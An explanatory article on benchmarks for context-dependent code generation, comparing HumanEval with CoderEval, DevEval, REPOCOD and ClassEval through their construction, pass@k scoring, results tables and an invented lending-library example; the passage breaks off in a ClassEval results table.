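# Benchmarks for context-dependent code generation: CoderEval, ClassEval, CrossCodeEval and how they differ from HumanEval

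## What a code benchmark measures and what counts as context

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models and track their progress. The best known is HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021. Each of its problems requires one short Python function, and leading models now solve nearly all of them. Most programming, though, happens inside existing projects, where a new function has to fit code that someone else has written. A near-perfect HumanEval score may not predict how well a model does that work.

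Three benchmarks from 2023 test context-dependent code generation. *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has models write functions taken from real open-source projects. *ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has them write whole classes, which are bundles of functions that share data. *CrossCodeEval* has them complete a statement whose correct form depends on another file.

CoderEval, ClassEval and CrossCodeEval have the same basic parts as HumanEval. The prompt is everything the model receives, which is an English description of the task and usually some surrounding code. The reference solution is a correct answer that the model does not see. The scoring rule determines whether the model's answer counts as correct, either by running it or by comparing its text with the reference. The prompt matters most for work inside a project, because a model can use only what the prompt contains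 and what it learned in training.

### HumanEval

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. GitHub is the main site where programmers share code, and it stores that code in repositories, each holding all the files of a software project. The team wrote all 164 problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

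Each HumanEval prompt gives a function's signature (its name and inputs) and its docstring, the description programmers put at the top of a function. An average of 7.7 tests per problem check the answer. The prompt has to include the signature because the tests call the function by name, with inputs of a certain form, and would fail on a correct function with a different name.

One of the easiest HumanEval problems has the signature `incr_list(l: list)`. Its docstring begins "Return list with elements incremented by 1" and adds two examples, the first of which turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 4]`. The single line `return [i + 1 for i in l]` solves it, and the largest Codex model got it right in about nine samples out of ten. In a much harder problem, the model sees a complete function, `encode_cyclic`, which scrambles a string by rotating its letters in groups of three, and must write the function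 that unscrambles it. Codex solved this in about one sample out of 200.

HumanEval problems vary considerably in difficulty, and occasionally the model has to read other code, which is included in the prompt. Yu and colleagues classify every HumanEval problem as a standalone function, meaning one that uses only the language's built-ins and standard library. The solutions are short, averaging 11.5 lines by Du and colleagues' count and 7.8 by Yu and colleagues'.

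### Running the code or comparing its text

HumanEval uses execution-based scoring, in which a program runs the model's function against the tests and counts the answer as correct only if every test passes. Earlier evaluations often compared the answer's text with the reference solution, which can mark down a correct version of `incr_list` because it is written differently.

If the reference solution is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, a model that answers `return [x + 1 for x in l]` has only renamed a variable, and the function behaves identically. Exact match still marks the answer wrong because it requires the same text as the reference. The answer `return [i - 1 for i in l]` is wrong because it subtracts 1 instead of adding it. But it differs from the reference by only one character, so it gets a very high score on edit similarity, which measures how few character changes separate two texts.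 It also gets a perfect score on identifier match, which compares only the names in the code.

Chen and colleagues scored Codex's answers with BLEU, a measure of text overlap borrowed from machine translation, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They also argued that developers themselves use tests to judge code, since most teams will not merge a change until it passes some.

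*A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that running the code gives results only as good as the tests and works only for code that can run. HumanEval's original tests, for example, accept some wrong answers. The need for runnable code is a serious limit for code from real projects. A standalone function needs only Python, but a function from a project also needs the rest of the project and the right versions of all the libraries it uses. Yu and colleagues describe getting open-source projects to build and run as one of the main difficulties in making a benchmark of this kind. CrossCodeEval avoids this difficulty by comparing text, so its scores do not mean the same thing as a pass rate.

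### Pass@k

A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a working function once and a broken one the next time. Benchmarks deal with this through pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled solutions passes all the tests. One could simply draw k samples and look, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples, n, count the number c that pass, and compute for each problem:

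pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success. The benchmark score is the average of this result over all problems.

If a model writes ten solutions to a problem and three pass, then n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1, the fraction of groups containing only failures is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30, which is the pass rate. For k = 5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups contain only failures. That fraction is about 0.08, so pass@5 is about 0.92.

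Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut formula 1 − (1 − pass rate)⁵ is biased. It treats the five samples as drawn with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice, and its estimates are too low on average. For a pass rate of 0.30, it gives about 0.83.

Pass@k depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Achieving the second result in practice would require picking a correct answer out of the hundred, which Chen and colleagues say amounts to having an oracle that already knows the tests. A programmer looking at an autocomplete suggestion has no such oracle, so pass@1 is closer to ordinary use.

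### Where HumanEval stands in 2026

The best score in the 2021 paper with one sample per problem was 37.7%, from a version of Codex that had extra training on correct standalone functions. GPT-3, the general-purpose model OpenAI had released a year earlier, solved none of the problems. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports pass@1 scores from 90.7% to 95.2% for eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on a stricter version called HumanEval+. This version keeps the 164 problems and adds about 764 tests to each, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). An answer has to pass both the original and the new tests, so the same answers would score at least as high on plain HumanEval.

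The best and worst of the eight models differ by about seven problems out of 164, too few to rank them with any confidence. The 95% interval runs from 92.0% to 98.2% for Claude Opus 5, at the top, and from 86.2% to 94.8% for o3-pro, at the bottom. Even letting the models try out their code in a Python interpreter before answering changed the scores by less than two points in either direction.

The same eight models scored from 19.3% to 66.5% on the paper's own benchmark of simulated office work, with tasks such as handling a late parcel or an overdue insurance payment. Models within five points of each other on HumanEval+ can therefore score very differently on another benchmark. These results don't measure how the models would do in a repository, because the tasks are not programming tasks.

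*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and too close together to tell apart, and it names HumanEval as an example. HumanEval's small size is part of the reason. Across the 60 benchmarks studied, larger test sets tended to be less saturated, and a single HumanEval problem accounts for 0.6 of a percentage point of the score.

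They also stress that saturation can be good news, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. Mastery probably explains most of the saturation on HumanEval, though its problems and answers have been public since 2021 and models may have been trained on them. A model that passes 95% of HumanEval+ can very likely write a short function from a clear and complete description, but the description in a project is often incomplete.

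### What a function can need from its project

Here is an invented project for a small lending library. It has three files.

```python
# models.py
from dataclasses import dataclass
from datetime import date

@dataclass
class Loan:
    book_id: str
    due: date

# rules.py
from datetime import timedelta

LOAN_DAYS = 30

def next_open_day(day):
    """Return day, or the Monday after it if day is a Sunday."""
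    return day + timedelta(days=1) if day.weekday() == 6 else day

# desk.py
from datetime import timedelta
from models import Loan
from rules import LOAN_DAYS, next_open_day

def initials(name):
    """Return the initials of a name in capitals."""
    return "".join(word[0].upper() for word in name.split())

def due_date(start):
    """Return the date on which a book borrowed on start is due."""
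    return next_open_day(start + timedelta(days=LOAN_DAYS))

def days_late(loan: Loan, today):
    """Return how many days late a loan is, or 0."""
    return max(0, (today - loan.due).days)

class Desk:
    def __init__(self, limit):
        self.limit = limit
        self.loans = {}  # member number -> list of open Loans

    def can_borrow(self, member):
        """Return True if the member may borrow another book."""
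        return len(self.loans.get(member, [])) < self.limit
```

The function `initials` is standalone and could go into HumanEval as it is.

`due_date` could not, because it calls `next_open_day`, which is a private API. A private API is a function, class or variable that is defined inside a project and not described in public documentation. `LOAN_DAYS` is also private, but `timedelta` is part of Python's standard library, and any current model can use it.

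`can_borrow` is a method, a function that belongs to a class. It reads two fields, `self.limit` and `self.loans`, which all the methods of a `Desk` share. If the class also had a method for lending out a book, that method would write to `self.loans`, and both methods would have to use the same definition of what the field holds.

The difficult part of `days_late` is the value it receives, a `Loan`, because the class definition in `models.py` limits what the function can do with it. The field is named `due`, so `loan.due_date` or `loan.deadline` would crash. It holds a date, which Python can subtract from another date. If it held text, the same subtraction would crash. Limits like these are type constraints. The function's signature shows the name `Loan` but not its fields or their types.

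Yu and colleagues use "context" for the types, functions, variables and constants that a function uses but that are defined outside it, in its class, its file or the rest of the project. They also include third-party libraries, the packages that anyone can download. These libraries are a borderline case, since a model may have learned a popular one thoroughly in training. It is cleaner to reserve "context-dependent" for code that needs names from its own class, its own file or another file of the project. By Yu and colleagues' broader definition, more than 70% of the functions in popular open-source projects are not standalone.

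Suppose a model gets only the signature and docstring of `due_date`, as it would in HumanEval. A member borrows a book on Friday 5 June 2026. Thirty days later is Sunday 5 July, so the reference solution returns Monday 6 July. If the model writes a function with a two-week loan period, that function returns 19 June and fails the test, even though it is a sensible reading of the docstring. Better programming would not help, because the docstring fits many functions and only the rest of the project shows which one is correct.

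One could repair the docstring by stating the whole rule in it, including the thirty days and the move from Sunday to Monday. The model could then get the right date without seeing `rules.py`, by rewriting the Sunday rule inside `due_date`, and every test would pass. But the project would have two copies of the rule. If the library later started closing on Mondays as well, somebody would update `next_open_day`, and `due_date` would silently return wrong dates. Tests of the function's output don't detect this duplication. One of the few points in favour of comparing text is that identifier match does detect it, though crudely, because the name `next_open_day` is missing from the answer.

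### Missing information and misused information

The model that returned 19 June failed because it lacked information, but a model can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Suppose it sees the whole constructor of `Desk`, including the comment, and completes `can_borrow` with `return len(self.loans) < self.limit`. Both fields exist and the line runs, but `self.loans` has one entry per member, so the line counts members instead of one member's books. With a limit of five, the desk would stop lending to everybody once five members were in its records.

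A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model failed to use the project code it was given or never received that code, and published results include both kinds of failure. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on CoderEval, the models received only a function's name, signature and docstring. They attribute ChatGPT's poor results on functions that needed context to this limited input. A low score under those conditions is weak evidence that a model handles project code badly, because many of the problems depended on code the model never saw.

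The opposite case is *ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor to ClassEval. It gives the model a class skeleton with the constructor, method signatures and descriptions but no method bodies. The classes need nothing beyond Python's standard library, so the private names are in the skeleton or in code that the model writes. The best of five models still got only 45.6% of the classes right on the first try. The researchers sorted 500 failures by hand and attributed 38.0% to dependency errors, which missing project files cannot explain.

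The distinction matters in practice because retrieval, an automatic search of the repository for passages to add to the prompt, can supply missing information but doesn't help a model that misreads the information it has. The distinction is somewhat less clear for agents, which are models that can open files and run commands by themselves. An agent that never opens `rules.py` lacks the information in that file, even though it could have read it.

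Changing the prompt while keeping the task fixed is the direct way to tell whether a model lacked information or failed to use it. Yu and colleagues use the term oracle context for the outside definitions that the reference solution uses. For `due_date` these are `timedelta`, `LOAN_DAYS` and `next_open_day`. If a model that answered 19 June gets them in its prompt and now answers 6 July, it had lacked information. If it answers 5 July, it has applied the thirty-day loan period but not the Sunday rule, which was also in the prompt.

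## CoderEval and functions tested inside their own projects

Standalone functions, the kind HumanEval tests, are a minority in real software. Yu and colleagues found that more than 70% of functions in the 100 most popular Python projects and the 100 most popular Java projects on GitHub are non-standalone. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) did a similar count for their own benchmark, *DevEval*, and classed 73% of over a million functions from 500 Python repositories as non-standalone.

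The two figures use different definitions of a standalone function, so the second does not replicate the first. Yu and colleagues count a function that imports a third-party package such as `requests` as non-standalone, while Li and colleagues count it as standalone, because anybody can install `requests`. Li and colleagues' 73% covers only functions that use something from the repository itself, so it would be higher under Yu and colleagues' definition.

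Of CoderEval's 230 Python problems, 167 (73%) are not standalone by Yu and colleagues' definition, while Li and colleagues count only 146 (64%). The difference of 21 matches the number of problems that need a public package but nothing from their project. The nine-point gap is only a rough guide to how much higher the share would be under Yu and colleagues' definition in other code, since people picked the CoderEval problems by hand.

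Two teams with different samples both found that roughly seven functions in ten need something HumanEval doesn't test, though neither count covers companies' private code. Li and colleagues also found that a function that depends on its repository uses 3.22 of the repository's definitions on average. About 70% of these are in the function's own class or file and about 30% are in another file, so a model given only the current file has most of what a typical function needs.

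### Building the benchmark

CoderEval has 230 Python problems from 43 projects and 230 Java problems from 10. Yu and colleagues looked at the five projects with the most stars under each of 14 of the most frequent project tags on GitHub, including "json", "chat", "music" and "leetcode". They extracted the functions that had an English comment, ran on their platform and passed the project's original tests, leaving out test code and deprecated functions. Experienced developers then chose the functions they considered typical of real work. Each function also had to have more than three lines of code and a docstring that matched what the code does.

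Another rule kept only functions with fewer than ten contextual tokens, the outside names that a function uses. Yu and colleagues reasoned that a problem too hard for every model is no use in a benchmark. That makes sense for ranking models, but it removes the code that depends most on its project. Li and colleagues found about 1.7 repository definitions per dependent function in CoderEval, roughly half the average in their 500 repositories. CoderEval therefore tests a fairly mild form of context dependence, and a few functions with extreme numbers of dependencies can't explain its low scores.

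Thirteen engineers with at least three years' experience wrote a second docstring for every problem. Models had probably seen the original docstrings in training, and many of those docstrings described not only what the function does but also its internal logic or side effects. CoderEval includes both versions, so researchers can test whether the wording affects models' results.

Yu and colleagues started with each project's existing tests and measured their branch coverage, which is the share of a function's possible branches (such as the two sides of an `if`) that the tests exercise. Where coverage was below 100%, the first author wrote more tests by hand. The team then used a map of which functions call which others to select the tests that reach the target function, so an answer can be scored without running the project's whole test suite.

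The scoring platform runs in Docker, a system that packages software with everything it needs to run. Each Python project has its own Python version and libraries, and all the Java projects run on Java 17. The platform replaces the original function in its source file with the model's version and runs the relevant tests. For Java, it first recompiles the changed files, and an answer that doesn't compile fails. If `due_date`, the function from the invented lending library, were a CoderEval problem, its call to `next_open_day` would run the real function in `rules.py`. The same call would crash in HumanEval because its tests have no project around them.

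### Six levels of dependence

Yu and colleagues sort the problems into six levels by each function's most distant dependency. A function at one level must use something from that level, may use things from earlier levels, and must not use anything from later ones.

In the lending library example, `initials` is self-contained because it uses only Python's built-ins. A function that added thirty days to a date with `timedelta` would be "slib-runnable", meaning it needs the standard library. One that downloaded book covers with `requests` would be "plib-runnable", for public library. `can_borrow` is class-runnable because it reads the fields of its `Desk`. `due_date` is project-runnable because `LOAN_DAYS` and `next_open_day` are in another file. If somebody moved `due_date` into `rules.py` without changing its code, it would become file-runnable. The levels describe where the needed code is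 and don't measure how hard the function is to write.

The table gives ChatGPT's pass@1 at each level. Yu and colleagues report percentages, from which the problem counts can be worked out because each percentage must correspond to a whole number of correct answers.

| Level | Farthest thing the function needs | Python problems | Python pass@1 | Java problems | Java pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
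| Self-contained | Built-in functions, such as `min()` | 35 | 52.29% | 55 | 61.82% |
| Slib-runnable | Standard library, such as `os` | 28 | 15.36% | 25 | 71.60% |
| Plib-runnable | Public packages, such as `requests` | 21 | 21.43% | 1–5 | 0% |
| Class-runnable | Fields and methods of its class | 55 | 8.73% | 100 | 22.40% |
| File-runnable | Other code in its file | 68 | 21.03% | 1–5 | 0% |
| Project-runnable | Code in other files | 23 | 9.57% | 44 | 16.14% |

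### The 2023 results

Yu and colleagues tested three models: ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), CodeGen and PanGu-Coder. ChatGPT was by far the largest. CodeGen had 350 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and PanGu-Coder had 300 million. Several of the researchers had helped build PanGu-Coder. Each model wrote ten answers to every problem.

In Python, ChatGPT's pass@1 was 35.87% on standalone functions and 15.45% on the rest. In Java it was 64.88% and 19.67%. The smaller models showed the same pattern with lower scores, such as PanGu-Coder's 19.52% and 8.92% in Python. Of the 88 problems that all three models solved across both languages, 52 were standalone, although standalone functions make up only about 31% of the benchmark. For 139 of the 230 Python problems, no model produced a correct solution in ten attempts. Yu and colleagues also introduced Acc@K, which measures whether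 the answers contain the names from outside the function that the reference solution uses, and Acc@K scores broadly followed the pass rates.

The scores don't fall steadily from level to level, though. ChatGPT did as badly on Python functions that need only the standard library (15.36%) as on the non-standalone ones (15.45%), and it did better on functions that use other code in their file (21.03%). Its whole advantage on standalone Python functions came from the 35 self-contained problems. In Java, it did best on functions that need the standard library. The standard-library level has only 28 problems in one language and 25 in the other, so some of this is probably chance. The two Java rows at 0% cover only six problems in total, so they are close to meaningless.

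In the published results, ChatGPT's pass@10 of 82.86% on self-contained Python functions is almost certainly a misprint for 62.86%, or 22 of the 35 problems rather than 29. The same table lists its pass@10 on all standalone functions, which combine the self-contained and standard-library problems, as 47.62%, or 30 of 63. ChatGPT solved 8 of the 28 standard-library problems, which leaves 22 self-contained ones. With 29, the standalone score would have been 58.7%. The overall score is also consistent with this, since 30 standalone and 39 other problems make 69 of 230, or the reported 30.00%.

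The article's prose has other slips. It puts 17% of the Python problems at the standard-library level, 54% at the class level and 84% at the file level. These appear to be running totals, but the results table implies 27%, 60% and 90%. According to the prose, ChatGPT beat the smaller models at every level except class-runnable functions in Java, but in the table it also lost to them at two levels in Python. The table's numbers are the better ones to use because they are consistent with one another once the misprint is corrected.

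### Missing information or missing skill

Yu and colleagues conclude that models are substantially worse at generating non-standalone functions, and that improving their ability to use context is vital. But the scores don't measure how well the models use context, because the prompts didn't include it. CoderEval stores the oracle context of every problem and a list of everything the surrounding file defines or imports, but Yu and colleagues left testing prompts with this information for later.

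The small models' results suggest that the prompt was a large part of the problem. With ten attempts, ChatGPT and PanGu-Coder, a much weaker model, each solved 23.35% of the non-standalone Python functions. On functions that depend on their class, PanGu-Coder did better, at 21.82% against 14.55%. If skill were the main limit, ChatGPT would probably have done better than PanGu-Coder. It did with one attempt, 15.45% to 8.92%, so skill mattered too. But when both models have to guess names that they can't see, ten varied guesses from a weak model may succeed as often as ten from a strong one. PanGu-Coder may also have seen some of these projects in training.

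The comparison with HumanEval is less tidy than ChatGPT's scores alone would suggest. These are the pass@10 scores:

| Model | HumanEval, Python | CoderEval, Python | HumanEval, Java | CoderEval, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 22.80% | 23.48% | 9.45% | 33.48% |
| PanGu-Coder | 22.73% | 27.39% | 18.63% | 43.04% |
| ChatGPT | 72.96% | 30.00% | 67.23% | 46.09% |

Both small models scored higher on CoderEval than on HumanEval, and in Java the difference was very large. In Python it was small, and at pass@5 HumanEval scores were higher by less than a point. The Python scores on HumanEval come from the models' own papers, so the conditions may not match exactly. Yu and colleagues explain that HumanEval's problems are more algorithmic, while CoderEval's standalone functions tend to be simple and practical, such as turning an integer into a string. A weak model can write such functions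 even if it can't solve the algorithmic problems. Which benchmark gives the higher score therefore depends on the model. ChatGPT's pass@1 in Java was nearly the same on both, at 38.21% on HumanEval and 35.39% on CoderEval.

CoderEval's Python functions are also longer, averaging 32 lines, about four times as many as HumanEval's. So even ChatGPT's drop of 43 points in the Python columns combines the effects of context dependence, longer functions and a different kind of task. Comparing levels within CoderEval isolates the effect of context dependence better, because all the functions come from the same projects, but the levels may still differ in difficulty for other reasons.

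Docstring wording also affected the scores. With the engineers' rewritten docstrings, ChatGPT's pass@1 rose from 21.13% to 26.61% in Python but fell from 35.39% to 26.96% in Java, on the same functions and tests. The Java rewrites shared about 27% of their words with the originals, compared with 55% in Python. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model trained mainly on one language handles new phrasing better. The Java score may also have fallen because ChatGPT had seen the original docstrings next to their code. In either case, wording alone shifted a score by about eight points, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between CoderEval scores.

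### DevEval

Li and colleagues wanted a benchmark whose mix of functions matched real repositories. They took the 50 leading repositories in each of ten popular programming topics on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. From these 500 repositories they extracted 590,365 functions, leaving out empty functions and those that only initialise something. Only 3,764 had runnable tests. Thirteen developers spent about 674 hours writing new descriptions of the functions, then labelled the definitions that each reference solution uses. After these steps, 2,846 functions remained. From this pool Li and colleagues chose a set with 27% standalone functions, the same share as in the 500 repositories.

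The published version of DevEval has 1,825 problems from 115 repositories, all in Python, which makes it about eight times the size of CoderEval's Python half. Its functions also depend more on their projects. Those that use definitions from their repository use 3.41 on average, and 30% of these definitions are in another file, compared with 19% in CoderEval. The descriptions are more than twice as long as CoderEval's. An earlier version of DevEval averaged 7.95 tests per problem, about as many as HumanEval.

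DevEval's main advantage over the CoderEval experiments is that Li and colleagues ran the same problems with and without the surrounding code. Given only the description and signature, gpt-4 had a pass@1 of 17.40%. This rose to 47.44% with the code above the function in its file, and to 53.04% with the code both above and below. The other models also improved greatly with surrounding code. For example, DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went from 14.99% to 46.32%. Li and colleagues point to gpt-4's much higher score on HumanEval, which they give as 80% in one place and 88.4% in another. Providing the code above and below the function closes more than half of the gap between 17.40% and either figure.

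The gap that Yu and colleagues found between standalone and dependent functions disappears when gpt-4 has the file. Without context, gpt-4 scored 11.04% on dependent functions and about 35% on standalone ones, a figure inferred from its overall score. In the best setting, it scored 53.58% on dependent functions and 53.04% on all problems, so its score on standalone functions can't have been higher than 53.04%.

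This is strong evidence that missing information caused most of the gap, at least for gpt-4 on DevEval. It doesn't show that gpt-4 used the context well, since nearly half of its answers were still wrong. Li and colleagues report that models struggled most with definitions in other files, which these prompts did not include. Code below the missing function can also contain calls to it, which show how it should behave. A developer adding a new function to a file usually has no such calls, so 47.44% may be closer to ordinary use than 53.04%.

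Li and colleagues also measured how many of the repository definitions used in the reference solution appear in the model's answer. Without context, gpt-4's answers still included 16.85% of them. Programmers give functions descriptive names, so a model writing code to send a request may correctly guess `send_request()`. A correct answer to a context-dependent problem therefore doesn't prove that the prompt contained the context.

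### REPOCOD

REPOCOD, from Purdue University's *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?*, is a harder benchmark with 980 Python problems from 11 large projects, including the astronomy library Astropy. Each problem asks for a complete function, given its signature and docstring. The reference solutions average 331.6 tokens (the word fragments models read and write), and each problem has an average of 313.5 tests written by developers. More than 58% of the problems need code from elsewhere in their file or repository, and about half need code from another file.

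REPOCOD argues that earlier benchmarks use tasks that are too simple, sometimes only a single line, and measure correctness poorly. The second criticism doesn't apply to CoderEval, which runs whole functions against tests in their own projects. But its problems rarely require code outside the current file. Only 23 of 230 in Python (10%) and 44 of 230 in Java are project-level. A model that saw only the current file could in principle solve 90% of the Python problems, but it would have the context it needs for only about half of REPOCOD's.

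OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest pass@1 in the original evaluation of REPOCOD, at 27.35%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 19.80%. Dependencies can't fully explain these low scores, because about 42% of the problems are self-contained. Even if all the problems GPT-4o solved were self-contained, it still failed about a third of that group. Long functions with hundreds of tests are hard to get right whether or not they depend on other files.

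The models drew on three sources of context: sparse retrieval, which looks for passages that share words with the task; dense retrieval, which looks for passages with a similar meaning; and the rest of the current file. Purdue University lists twelve models with one source each. Six, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are listed with the current file, three with sparse retrieval and three with dense retrieval. So no source was best for every model, and searching the whole repository often had no advantage over showing the file that the function belongs to. By Li and colleagues' counts, most of what a function needs is usually nearby, which makes this result less surprising.

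*ProjAgent* (2026) found a very different ranking with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Pass@1 was 14.98% with the current file as context, 26.58% with sparse retrieval and 28.83% with dense retrieval. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, though differences between the models and in how each team cut long files to fit the prompt may explain part of the discrepancy.

The same paper's method scored 41.14%. It splits the target function into steps and searches the repository for functions that carry out similar steps, even if they deal with another subject. It then adds the classes, functions and constants that the target file can reach through its imports, and checks the answer with static analysis, for example to see whether every called function exists. Every row of the comparison uses the same model, so the result shows how much the choice of context can matter. But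 the method prepares its search by starting with the files that contain the most benchmark problems, which a developer working on a new function could not know. The experiment that removes one component at a time is also unreliable, because it reports 41.14% for the full system on Astropy alone, while the paper elsewhere reports 21.16% for the same system on that project.

### Newer models on the three benchmarks

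Researchers still use CoderEval, DevEval and REPOCOD in 2026, but often with models that were not at the frontier even when released. *MRCoder* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested two open models with about seven billion parameters each on CoderEval's Python problems and on DevEval. *SpecAgent* (2025) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a somewhat larger open model, on REPOCOD. The table gives each model's pass@1 with its best retrieval method and, where the papers report it, without retrieved code.

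| Benchmark | Model | No retrieved code | Best retrieval method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval (Python) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 24.4% | 40.0% |
| CoderEval (Python) | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25.2% | 36.5% |
| DevEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| DevEval | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 13.4% | 27.6% |
| REPOCOD | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | – | 41.14% |
| REPOCOD | Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | 24.69% |

Without retrieved code, the two small models scored about the same on CoderEval as ChatGPT did in 2023, when it got between 21% and 27% depending on the docstring. This again fits the idea that the prompt limits how high a model can score, although a test with much stronger models would be more convincing.

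The DevEval rows allow a rough check on Li and colleagues' results. Without context, Li and colleagues measured 12.54% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, close to the 13.4% that Wang and colleagues found for a version of the same model. With the surrounding file, Li and colleagues got between 36% and 41%, while Wang and colleagues' best retrieval method reached only 27.6%. The problem sets differed somewhat, because Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,462 of 1,825 problems whose reference solutions passed their own tests on the team's machines. The gap is still large, which suggests that a low DevEval score can come from a search that missed the right passages as well as from a weak model.

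The REPOCOD rows are even less comparable. *SpecAgent* prepares context for each file before any request for a new function, and it works from a cleaned copy of the repository so that traces of the answer don't leak into the prompt. When *ProjAgent* rebuilt this method from its description and ran it with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, it scored 34.52%, ten points more than in the table. These numbers can't show which of the two Qwen models is better at writing code.

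Other recent papers use somewhat stronger models. *TICoder* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on CoderEval and DevEval, and *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini on DevEval. In February 2026, REPOCOD's public leaderboard still listed no models newer than the GPT-4o generation.

There are practical reasons for this. Wang and colleagues chose open models because they needed the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. They also had limited computing power. *ProjAgent* reads the model's internal activations, and each evaluation requires generating and running code for all 980 problems. Both papers are about improving retrieval, for which a small model is good enough, and neither measures how well the best available model writes code inside a project.

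## ClassEval and the generation of whole classes

In CoderEval, DevEval and REPOCOD, a model writes one function, and all the code around it is finished and correct. In ClassEval, the model writes all the methods of a class, so it also writes some of the code those methods depend on. If one method stores a member's loans as a list and another treats them as a number, each may look fine separately, but the class won't work.

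### A hundred hand-written classes

Du and colleagues wrote ClassEval's 100 Python tasks by hand to reduce the risk that models had seen the answers in training. The work took about 500 person-hours. They took topics from older benchmarks, packages on PyPI and their own brainstorming. The tasks include 27 management systems, such as student registration and cinema booking, and 26 data-formatting tasks. The rest cover mathematics, games, files, databases and text processing. The people who wrote the reference solutions had not worked on the task descriptions or the tests.

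The classes have 412 methods, or 4.12 each on average, and the average solution is 45.7 lines long. The model receives a class skeleton without method bodies. The constructor, if there is one, sets up the fields and their default values, and the method descriptions often include example inputs and outputs.

Du and colleagues avoided classes whose methods don't depend on one another, since such a class would amount to several HumanEval problems in one file. Of the 412 methods, 314 (76%) use a field of the class or call another of its methods. More methods use fields (269) than call another method (107), and only 58 are standalone.

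Du and colleagues excluded networking, graphical interfaces, data visualisation, system programming and concurrency (code in which several things run at once) from ClassEval because they often involve other classes or are hard to check with simple tests. They also limited method parameters to basic types such as numbers and text, so the lending library's `days_late`, which receives a `Loan` object, couldn't be a ClassEval method. `due_date` couldn't be one either, because no task involves another file of a project.

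ClassEval covers only the context inside one class but gives the model nearly all of it. A low score on CoderEval may mean that the prompt left out names the model needed, whereas in ClassEval either the skeleton provides those names or the model defines them itself.

### Tests of methods and of whole classes

One ClassEval task is a vending machine class with the fields `inventory` and `balance`. A test of its `purchase_item` method stocks the machine with ten Cokes at $1.25 each, sets the balance to $1.25 and buys one. It then checks that the method returned the remaining balance, 0.0, and that `inventory` contains nine Cokes. A method that deducted the price but left the stock unchanged would fail this test, but it would pass one that checked only the return value, as HumanEval's tests do.

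This is a method-level test. It sets the fields directly and calls only `purchase_item`, so a bug in the method that accepts coins can't affect the result. Class-level tests call several methods in a row. The class-level test for the vending machine inserts a coin, buys a Coke, adds ten more Cokes and displays the contents, which should include 19 Cokes. If two methods used different formats for the products in `inventory`, this test would probably catch it.

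ClassEval has an average of 8.0 tests per method and 33.1 per class. The tests cover 98.2% of the branches in the reference solutions, compared with 83.2% for HumanEval's original tests. A method counts as correct if it passes all its method-level tests, and a class counts as correct if it passes all its method-level and class-level tests.

ClassEval's hand-written tasks can contain mistakes. In the published illustration of the vending machine skeleton, the constructor sets `inventory` to an empty list and `balance` to an empty dictionary, but the examples and tests use a dictionary for `inventory` and a number for `balance`. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) describes ClassEval-TDD, a repaired version of the benchmark that corrects inconsistent skeletons, among other things.

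### Three ways to generate a class

Du and colleagues tested 11 models with three generation strategies. In holistic generation, the model receives the skeleton and writes the whole class at once. In incremental generation, it writes one method at a time and sees the methods it has already written. In compositional generation, it also writes one method at a time but sees only the signatures of the other methods, and the finished methods are put together at the end. The prompt always includes the constructor, so even compositional generation provides more context than HumanEval.

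Suppose the lending library's `Desk` had a second method, `lend`, and the model wrote it first. With incremental generation, the model would see how `lend` stores a loan before writing `can_borrow`. That helps if `lend` is correct and misleads the model if it isn't. With compositional generation, the model would have to rely on the constructor's comment about what `self.loans` holds.

Holistic generation was best only for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. With five attempts per class, it raised the share of correct classes by 6 to 9 points over the other strategies for GPT-4, and by 4 to 14 points for GPT-3.5. The other models did better when they generated one method at a time. CodeGeeX and SantaCoder, for example, gained 9 and 7 points with incremental rather than holistic generation. WizardCoder and Instruct-StarCoder did better with compositional than with incremental generation.

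Du and colleagues suggest that the weaker models used long prompts poorly, especially information in the middle. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prompt length, because writing one method at a time also shortens each answer.

### The 2023 scores

The table gives pass@1 for seven of the models with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so produces one fixed answer. Each ClassEval score comes from the strategy that gave that model the most correct classes, which slightly inflates the scores.

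| Model | HumanEval functions | ClassEval methods | ClassEval classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| WizardCoder | 59.8% | 35.5% | 11.0% |
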